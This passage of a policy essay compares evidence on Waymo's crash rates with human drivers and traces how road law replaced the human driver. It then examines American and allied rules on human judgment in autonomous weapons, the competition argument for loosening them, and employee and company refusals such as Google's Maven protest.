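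Waymo has an obvious interest in such figures, but it publishes the underlying data, so others can check them. Its method comes from a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by its own staff, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that were serious enough for a person to normally report to the police, and human drivers had 4.06, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo, very close to the company's own figure.

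The disputes are mostly about the human crash rate that Waymo is compared with. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

The choice of city matters more, because Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human estimate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Much of the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco is therefore due to the high human estimate there. In the IIHS study, the reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, though the Austin sample was small (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)).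 Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in which crashes count as reportable to police may explain the San Francisco figure. Even if Waymo used the low Phoenix estimate for every city, it would still report about two-thirds fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo reasonably responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. Empty seats also can't explain the drop in injured pedestrians.

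Streetsblog USA raises the better objection that the average human driver is too low a standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo would like a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, who in turn had fewer claims than drivers in general. This suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than quite good drivers, although people who drive recent models aren't always sober.

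All of this evidence comes from city streets. The IIHS study included no freeway driving, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The evidence also covers only one company, Waymo. Tesla is testing driverless cars too, and Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe Tesla's cars are.

### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

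Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a comparison based on deaths alone. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have had about three fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. By chance, they would have none about one time in twenty, and no more than one about one time in five. Even having no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore be only modest evidence that the cars kill fewer people. If the cars halved the rate of fatal crashes, they would have to drive roughly 1.5 billion miles before chance became an unlikely explanation for the lower rate.

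With numbers this small, a single ambiguous case can change the result. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). Those facts alone give little reason to blame the Waymo, but a method that ignores fault may have to count his death.

Serious injuries provide better evidence for now. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Since deaths and serious injuries tend to have the same causes, such as high speed and late braking, the cars very likely also cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on the streets where they drive. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers, though a company's simulation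 of its own product is weaker evidence than its injury record. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### Open investigations

Average crash rates may not reveal a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they might drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin had recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November, but most of the incidents NHTSA has since counted happened after November. On 9 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA had also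 opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

Another recall, in June 2026, covered nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Injury figures don't include cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even if it comes close to a student. As with drones, a software fault can affect every vehicle that runs the software, but engineers can also fix it in thousands of cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers. The school bus inquiry is a test of whether they can make such fixes reliably.

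## How road law gave up the requirement of a human driver

Driverless taxis needed a change in the law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. At the time, only a person could control a vehicle, so the drafters were not taking a position on machines.

Governments loosened the rule in two steps. An amendment in force since March 2016 let software steer and brake if it met UN vehicle standards or the driver could override it, but still required a driver. In 2020 eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a second amendment to give "greater levels of legal certainty" as vehicles became more automated (UN Economic and Social Council, 2020).

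The second amendment, Article 34bis, keeps the driver requirement but treats it as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national law and any international technical rules, as the Department for Transport told the British Parliament in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021). An empty car can therefore legally count as having a driver. The amendment would fail only if at least a third of the parties rejected it or asked for a conference within twelve months. Too few did, and it took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. By contrast, a single government can block a decision in the CCW, whose parties decide by consensus.

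One of the four signs of erosion is a change in what a word covers while the rule stays intact. Here governments made the change publicly, on the understanding that each country would ensure "the duties normally placed on a driver are still fulfilled", as the Department for Transport put it. Countries have given those duties to different people and companies.

### Who took over the driver's duties

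A 2017 German law let software drive only if a driver was ready to intervene, according to the law firm Oppenhoff (2021). A 2021 law allows cars with no driver in approved areas, under a remote "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a natural person and is responsible for compliance with traffic law, according to another law firm, Hogan Lovells. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the car at any time, and the car must be able to reach a safe state by itself if it could continue only by breaking traffic law (Library of Congress, 2021).

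The German supervisor responds to the car's signals rather than watching it continuously, and so can do no more in the last second before a crash than Cruise's remote staff could. The role was designed partly to fit the Vienna Convention. Slides for the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) list "No driver", "No remote driving" and technical supervision "in line with" the convention. Bitkom, the technology industry's association, wants the law to let a company be the supervisor (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, 2026). That would remove the last named individual, but it would also reflect more accurately who controls a fleet.

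Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must set safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Someone in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while it drives itself. If no one aboard is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone dies as a result. The government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

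In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states regulate licensing and traffic. Texas has gone furthest in replacing the driver with software. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* makes the automated driving system "the operator of the vehicle" while it is engaged, and police issue tickets for its violations to the company or owner. To carry passengers without a driver, a company must state in writing that its cars are insured and can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely after a failure, but the cars do not have to pass a driving test.

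Texas has been able to enforce this since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department can suspend or revoke a company's authorisation if its cars have seriously injured someone or are likely to. But it must first give the company time to fix the problem, and the authorisation returns automatically if an appeal is not heard by the legal deadline.

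California requires more evidence. It first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018, according to the California State Assembly, 15 days after the Uber crash in Tempe. Officials had approved those rules before the crash and did not delay them. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the state's new rules. A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed or location, or the weather it may drive in. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break the law can send the manufacturer a notice, which it must answer within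 72 hours (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)).

The US federal government still has no test of whether software can drive. The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" in force before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A summary from the Office of Management and Budget says the tests should cover the areas where the system would be a car's "sole driver". A national strategy released in September 2026 repeats the plan but is not binding, as Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*.

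NHTSA has moved faster on rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless cars. In July it let the company Zoox put up to 2,500 of its purpose-built robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). A car that no one drives doesn't need pedals, but until the tests exist, it is largely up to the states and the companies themselves to judge whether the software drives well enough. NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects and order recalls, which it usually does after something has gone wrong.

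In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK. The rules require driving at least as good as a competent human's, audited safety management, on-board data recording, and reports on the cars' performance after they go on sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning but said they were not a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

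### Whom should the car save?

While lawyers were replacing the human driver in road law, psychologists asked what a car should do if it could not save everyone. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved.

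The researchers then asked people to imagine themselves in the car with a family member and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy it. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more pedestrians. In another survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without a law requiring the sacrifice to 21 with one. Bonnefon and his colleagues concluded that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. But these were hypothetical purchases of a product that hardly anyone had used, and a buyer might care more about the price than about a one-in-a-billion dilemma.

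Some of the same researchers ran a much larger project, the Moral Machine. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) collected nearly 40 million choices from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a car that could not stop and chose which of two groups it would kill. The groups varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, and some consisted of pets. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

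These results are a poor guide for lawmakers. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, and they had no option to have the car treat everyone alike. When Bigman and Gray added that option in 2020, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status, so much of the apparent preference for killing the old came from being forced to choose.

Bonnefon and his colleagues responded in 2019 to the objection that such dilemmas hardly ever arise. They argued that engineers still divide risk among road users. The table gives invented figures for a large fleet that passes cyclists on narrow roads many millions of times a year.

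| Where the cars drive when passing | Cyclists killed | People in cars killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Half a metre further from the cyclist | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Whoever sets the passing distance decides whether four more cyclists or two more people in cars will die, even though each pass is very safe and no car in the table ever chooses between two people. Bonnefon's surveys suggest that customers would prefer the first row, and cyclists are not the ones buying the cars. This is a better reason for public rules than the trolley dilemma, because this trade-off arises every time a car overtakes.

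### The German ethics rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry and chaired by a former constitutional judge published twenty rules for automated driving. Under the rules, governments should approve the cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Protecting people comes before protecting animals or property. If an accident is unavoidable, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. People who create the risk may not sacrifice those who have no part in it. The rules also prohibit "offsetting" victims against one another, but the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

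The 2021 law adopted the most definite of these rules. According to the Library of Congress, a car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if harm to people is unavoidable, it may not give some people more weight than others because of personal characteristics. The law does not settle whether the car may consider the number of lives at stake or sacrifice a bystander.

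The ban rules out the preference for the young found in the Moral Machine experiment, but it need not stop a car from giving children more room than adults. Children are more likely to run into the road, so the extra room reflects the chance of a collision, not the value of the child's life. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a neural network could learn from recorded driving to brake later for some kinds of people, leaving no written rule for an inspector to find. Regulators would have to test how the car behaves around different people.

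### Who is liable after a death

Compensating victims is the easier part. In Germany the registered keeper of a car is liable for the harm it causes even if the keeper is not at fault, and liability for a driverless car is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit. In Britain the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer. American victims can sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, and Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. A new EU directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, so victims can claim for defective software without proving negligence.

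Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. Prosecutors charged the backup driver in Tempe but not Uber, and a Waymo has no backup driver to charge. If a Waymo killed someone, prosecutors would have to show that the company or one of its managers had committed a crime, which is hard when hundreds of engineers each wrote a small part of the software. Texas can ticket the company, but that is a small penalty for a death. Lawmakers have mostly accepted this gap in return for compensation and fewer crashes.

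### Why the law changed more easily for cars than for weapons

Driverless cars have met some public resistance. In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in one. Washington, DC still requires a driver, and in summer 2026 the Teamsters union sued California for allegedly failing to analyse the economic and human costs of driverless trucks (Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). These objections are mainly about safety and jobs, and hardly anyone argues that a flawless car would still wrong the people it failed to save.

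The most important difference between self-driving cars and autonomous weapons is that the cars are not deployed to kill. A car can easily comply with the German ban on weighing people by personal features, because it can be programmed to try to avoid everyone. A weapon aimed at people has to sort them by features such as uniform, behaviour or apparent age.

Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers, who are involved in most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year, so keeping the driver has an obvious drawback. Armies publish no comparable figures for soldiers or for weapons.

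Victims of car accidents can usually claim compensation, whereas a family whose house an air force bombs by mistake rarely has any enforceable claim. A regulator can also take a company's cars off the road, but no outside body has that power over an army. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

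A government could provide some of this for weapons by publishing error rates, compensating victims and giving an independent inspector power to ground a system. These measures would answer much of the practical case against autonomous weapons. But the deaths would still be intended, so people who object to machines choosing whom to kill would have little reason to change their minds.

### Does accepting cars lead to accepting weapons?

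The best evidence gives little support to the idea that people who accept driverless cars will eventually let software choose military targets. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) analysed surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020 about autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. Opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two surveys, even as companies expanded their tests of driverless cars.

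Few Americans had ridden in a driverless car by 2020, so later experience could have a different effect. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who like AI are more likely to accept an autonomous defence system, which suggests the opposite, but their finding concerns AI in general, not cars. A better test would be to survey people before and after robotaxis arrive in their city and compare them with people in a similar city without robotaxis. No published study appears to have done this.

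A government could also copy Article 34bis in its weapons policy and treat the requirement for human judgment as satisfied whenever a weapon passed certain tests. Supporters of autonomous weapons can now point out that the UN's rules for cars use a standard much like the one Arkin proposed for weapons. So far there is no sign that officials who write weapons policy have borrowed from road law. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, almost ten years before the amended Vienna Convention took effect, so the amendment can't be why the Pentagon allowed them.

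## National military rules on human judgment

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so apart from the general law of war, the limits on them come from each country's own military rules. The American rules, Directive 3000.09, are unusually detailed and mostly public. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued them in 2012, and the Pentagon revised them in 2023.

### What the American directive requires

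The directive neither prohibits nor permits any particular weapon, but people have misread it. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Pentagon leaders took it as a bureaucratic barrier to building them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop, and the 2023 version doesn't either.

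According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". An unintended engagement hits people or objects the commander did not mean to attack. The directive is therefore mainly a rule against accidents. It does not address the objection that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however well it chooses.

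The procedure in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) works roughly like this:

1. Officials check whether the directive covers the system. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon. Target-proposing software such as Maven therefore seems to fall outside it.
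2. Engineers must design the weapon to "allow" the people who command and operate it to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
3. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to non-targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
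4. Before troops get the weapon, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. This time they check the results of realistic tests, the operators' training, the controls for switching the weapon off and the final legal review.

The weapon has to go through both reviews again if engineers substantially change its software or commanders want to use it against very different targets.

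The design standard requires that weapons "allow" commanders to exercise judgment, which a commander can do by choosing the place, time and type of target, then leaving the rest to the weapon. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, notes that the limit on area was new in 2023 and means the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams indefinitely. But the revision also softened the testing requirement. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, and now they must "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

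Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming them

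The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. An autonomous weapon that targets people would need both reviews, but the directive doesn't ban it. Scharre also shows that the 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Under the old text, a supervised weapon was exempt only if it was in the same place as people who could physically shut it down. The revision also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which isn't limited to fast or massed attacks.

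The deputy secretary of defense can also waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text required three officials to request a waiver together, but now any one of four can request it. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process, though the design standard and the law of war still apply under a waiver. The 2026 defence act includes a provision on these waivers, which LawAI, a legal research group, lists among the act's notable parts.

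There is little evidence of how the reviews work in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Breaking Defense (2023) infers that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed a review or every such weapon had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. The reviews may still have deterred officers who saw the directive as a barrier from proposing weapons that would need one.

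There is also reason to doubt that the Pentagon follows its own rules closely. The directive requires weapons that use AI to meet the department's ethical principles for AI. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the watchdog surveyed included software for recognising targets.

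### "Always been in the loop"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, and its senior reviews are a way to get approval for weapons that attack without one. In June 2026, however, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

The official's claim also conflicts with the military's own history. In 2003, a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a Navy jet without anyone approving the shot. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, but by that standard a minefield also has a human in the loop, because someone decided to lay it.

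More charitably, the official may have meant that the United States has never fielded an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, though the official could have said so plainly. Just Security found no reports that it has fielded one, but also found no Pentagon statement directly denying it. The wording may just be a press officer's imprecision, but if the Pentagon adopts it, the public will lose the clearest term for the stricter standard.

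### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

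The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control. But it defines control as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to having a person on the loop than in the loop. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment".

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version of the directive could be found as of early December 2026, so any changes are unknown. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new text without announcing it, as it reportedly did with its targeting doctrine in April.

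If a new version of the directive appears, small edits could matter more than any statement of principle. Deleting the word "materiel" from the exemptions would let the armed forces field, without a senior review, some supervised weapons that target people. A looser definition of "specific target group" would reclassify some autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous. The directive could also become broader. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring software that proposes targets under the rules.

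Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that targeting software recommends, and how it would balance speed against the risk that an enemy tampers with the weapons. He also asked if the Pentagon had assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to get American forces expelled from allied countries. He asked what protects civilians in the countries that host American forces, and whether those countries' governments had been told which weapons are on their territory. Finally, he asked who is responsible for preventing civilian harm, particularly in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on autonomous weapons.

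Gallego asked for answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS. He asked practical questions about American troops and bases, and did not ask whether a machine should make the decision at all. That was probably sensible, because Hegseth would find it hard to dismiss a question about friendly fire as squeamishness.

### The defence bill

Congress could put the requirement for human judgment into law, where a defence secretary could not change it alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, unlike the directive, specifies some of what that requires. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it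 selected its targets. The draft would also write the senior reviews into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its human-judgment clauses largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any autonomous weapon that uses AI. Read literally, this requirement would rule out a drone that hunts without a radio link, since nobody can monitor it after launch.

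The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would direct the department to update the directive and extend it to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it was unclear whether the Senate's clauses would survive. Even if they do, the weapons will still need testing, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds.

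### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the armed forces, and the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

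The plan is less alarming than the name. Most of the announcement concerned buying cheap drones quickly and training people to use them, and many of those drones will have pilots. Neither the announcement nor the mission statement in the memo changes who approves an attack. However, the mission statement refers to cost, speed and scale but not to human judgment, and a four-star commander whose job is to spread these weapons will have strong influence when officials decide how strict the reviews should be. The choice of name also suggests that the government is not embarrassed by autonomous warfare.

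### What other countries' rules would allow

Several of America's allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares their wording. Britain's 2024 rules on military AI require "appropriate human oversight", and a broader British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Each government decides what is appropriate, so these phrases rule out very little by themselves.

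The differences can still matter when allies fight together. In a hypothetical scenario in The Cove, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software. The officer asks a legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia has not published a standard that would resolve the question.

China has told other governments that it would support a ban, but only on an extremely narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper, it described these as weapons that are lethal, operate with no human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon has all five features. A commander would have little use for one that did, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. China could therefore support such a ban and keep every autonomous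 weapon it is likely to build.

Russia proposed a definition of autonomous weapons in 2019 that left out munitions, which would arguably exclude any drone that explodes on impact. Israel has endorsed human judgment in general terms but has published nothing as detailed as the American directive.

Ukraine's position is less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But it also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons that use AI. Perhaps the ministry has rules for particular operations but no general policy. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the armed forces are testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea.

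We can compare these rules using the earlier example of the drone above the valley road. This version explodes on impact and has no radio link, so nobody can stop it after launch. The commander sends it to patrol five kilometres of road for an hour and attack any tank.

| Rules or definition | Would they allow the drone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Yes, after both senior reviews or with a waiver | Its time and area are limited, but it has no supervisor, so it isn't exempt |
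| US Senate committee's draft | Probably not | Operators must be able to supervise and stop it |
| Britain | Unclear | The limits set at launch might count as "context-appropriate" involvement |
| NATO | Probably | A commander is clearly responsible for it |
| China's proposed ban | Yes | It attacks only tanks and doesn't learn |
| Russia's definition | Probably | It is arguably a munition |
| Israel | Unclear | There is no detailed public rule |
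| Ukraine's ministry rules | No | Nobody verifies the target |

The country with the strictest rule also has the most urgent need for drones that can kill without human supervision, and its forces are testing similar ones despite the rule. Written rules are therefore weak evidence of what an army will do when it is losing soldiers.

Small changes to the drone also have odd results under the American directive. If it hunted infantry instead of tanks, it would need the same two approvals. The officials might well refuse, but the directive would not require them to. If a supervisor could cancel the drone's attacks by radio, it would still need both approvals, because it attacks rather than defends. But if the commander used that supervised drone to protect a convoy of driverless supply trucks from enemy vehicles, it would need no senior review.

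### The argument from competition

The main argument for loosening these rules is that enemies will not follow them.

1. An army that waits for a person to approve each attack is slower than one that doesn't, and it cannot attack at all when the enemy jams its radio links.
2. Between otherwise equal armies, the faster one tends to win.
3. At least one likely enemy will not wait.
4. So a state that insists on human approval risks defeat, and should stop insisting.

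Trump's memorandum relies on the third premise, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must consider what adversaries are doing. The premise has some support, since Russia has probably already used a drone in Zaporizhzhia that chose its own target. There is also a moral argument that the norm would have protected nobody if Ukraine lost the war because it obeyed the norm and then came under the rule of an army that ignored it. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

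The first premise is true of incoming missiles and jammed drones, but much of war does not require such speed. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and the United States could have spent another day checking it with almost no disadvantage. The second premise is also doubtful, since the fast pace of American strikes on Iran did not bring a quick victory.

Critics also reply that the machines are not reliable enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this reason when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He also said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so he could drop his objection as the technology improves.

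A hypothetical example shows how speed trades off against reliability. Suppose an army that waits for human approval hits 80 of every 100 enemy trucks it finds, because the other 20 drive away. If it stops waiting, it makes 100 strikes, hitting 95 trucks and five other things. Whether the 15 extra trucks justify the five mistakes depends on what was hit by mistake. The trade is good if it was empty barns, but terrible if it was ambulances. The example also favors human approval by assuming that people make no mistakes.

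Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a drone that might attack their own side. But they can judge reliability only from tests, and the Pentagon is proposing to cut its testing office, which makes his confidence harder to share.

The risk of friendly fire is the argument against autonomous weapons most likely to persuade soldiers, because it is a military objection. Gallego's letter adds that an accident could lead an ally to stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason to cause an accident, perhaps by feeding false data to a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Haste can also defeat its own purpose, as it did when Patriot crews lost their authority to fire on their own because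 of the accidents in 2003.

The danger of escalation is more speculative. If two countries' drones patrol the same border and one mistakes a flare for an attack, it may fire, and the other side's drones may fire back before either government knows what has happened. Something similar happened in financial markets in May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, but rival armies have no shared system that could pause both sides. Still, a skirmish would become a war only if governments chose to escalate it. The risk is greatest where leaders also have only minutes to respond, as they might if the drones had attacked radars that warn of nuclear missiles.

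Every government can also make the competition argument. If each one drops human approval because its rivals might, none gains a lasting advantage and all have more accidents. This gives rivals a reason to agree on limits, but it gives a state little reason to hold back alone. An agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for human approval.

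## Companies, engineers and city councils that refused

No treaty or American statute stops a company from building a weapon that chooses its own targets, so the norm depends partly on people who refuse to help. Refusal is a weak form of enforcement, since a customer can usually find another supplier. How much a refusal matters depends on what the people refusing gave up and whether the refusal lasted.

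### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 Google's employees learned that the company was supplying software to Project Maven, which at the time sorted drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people.

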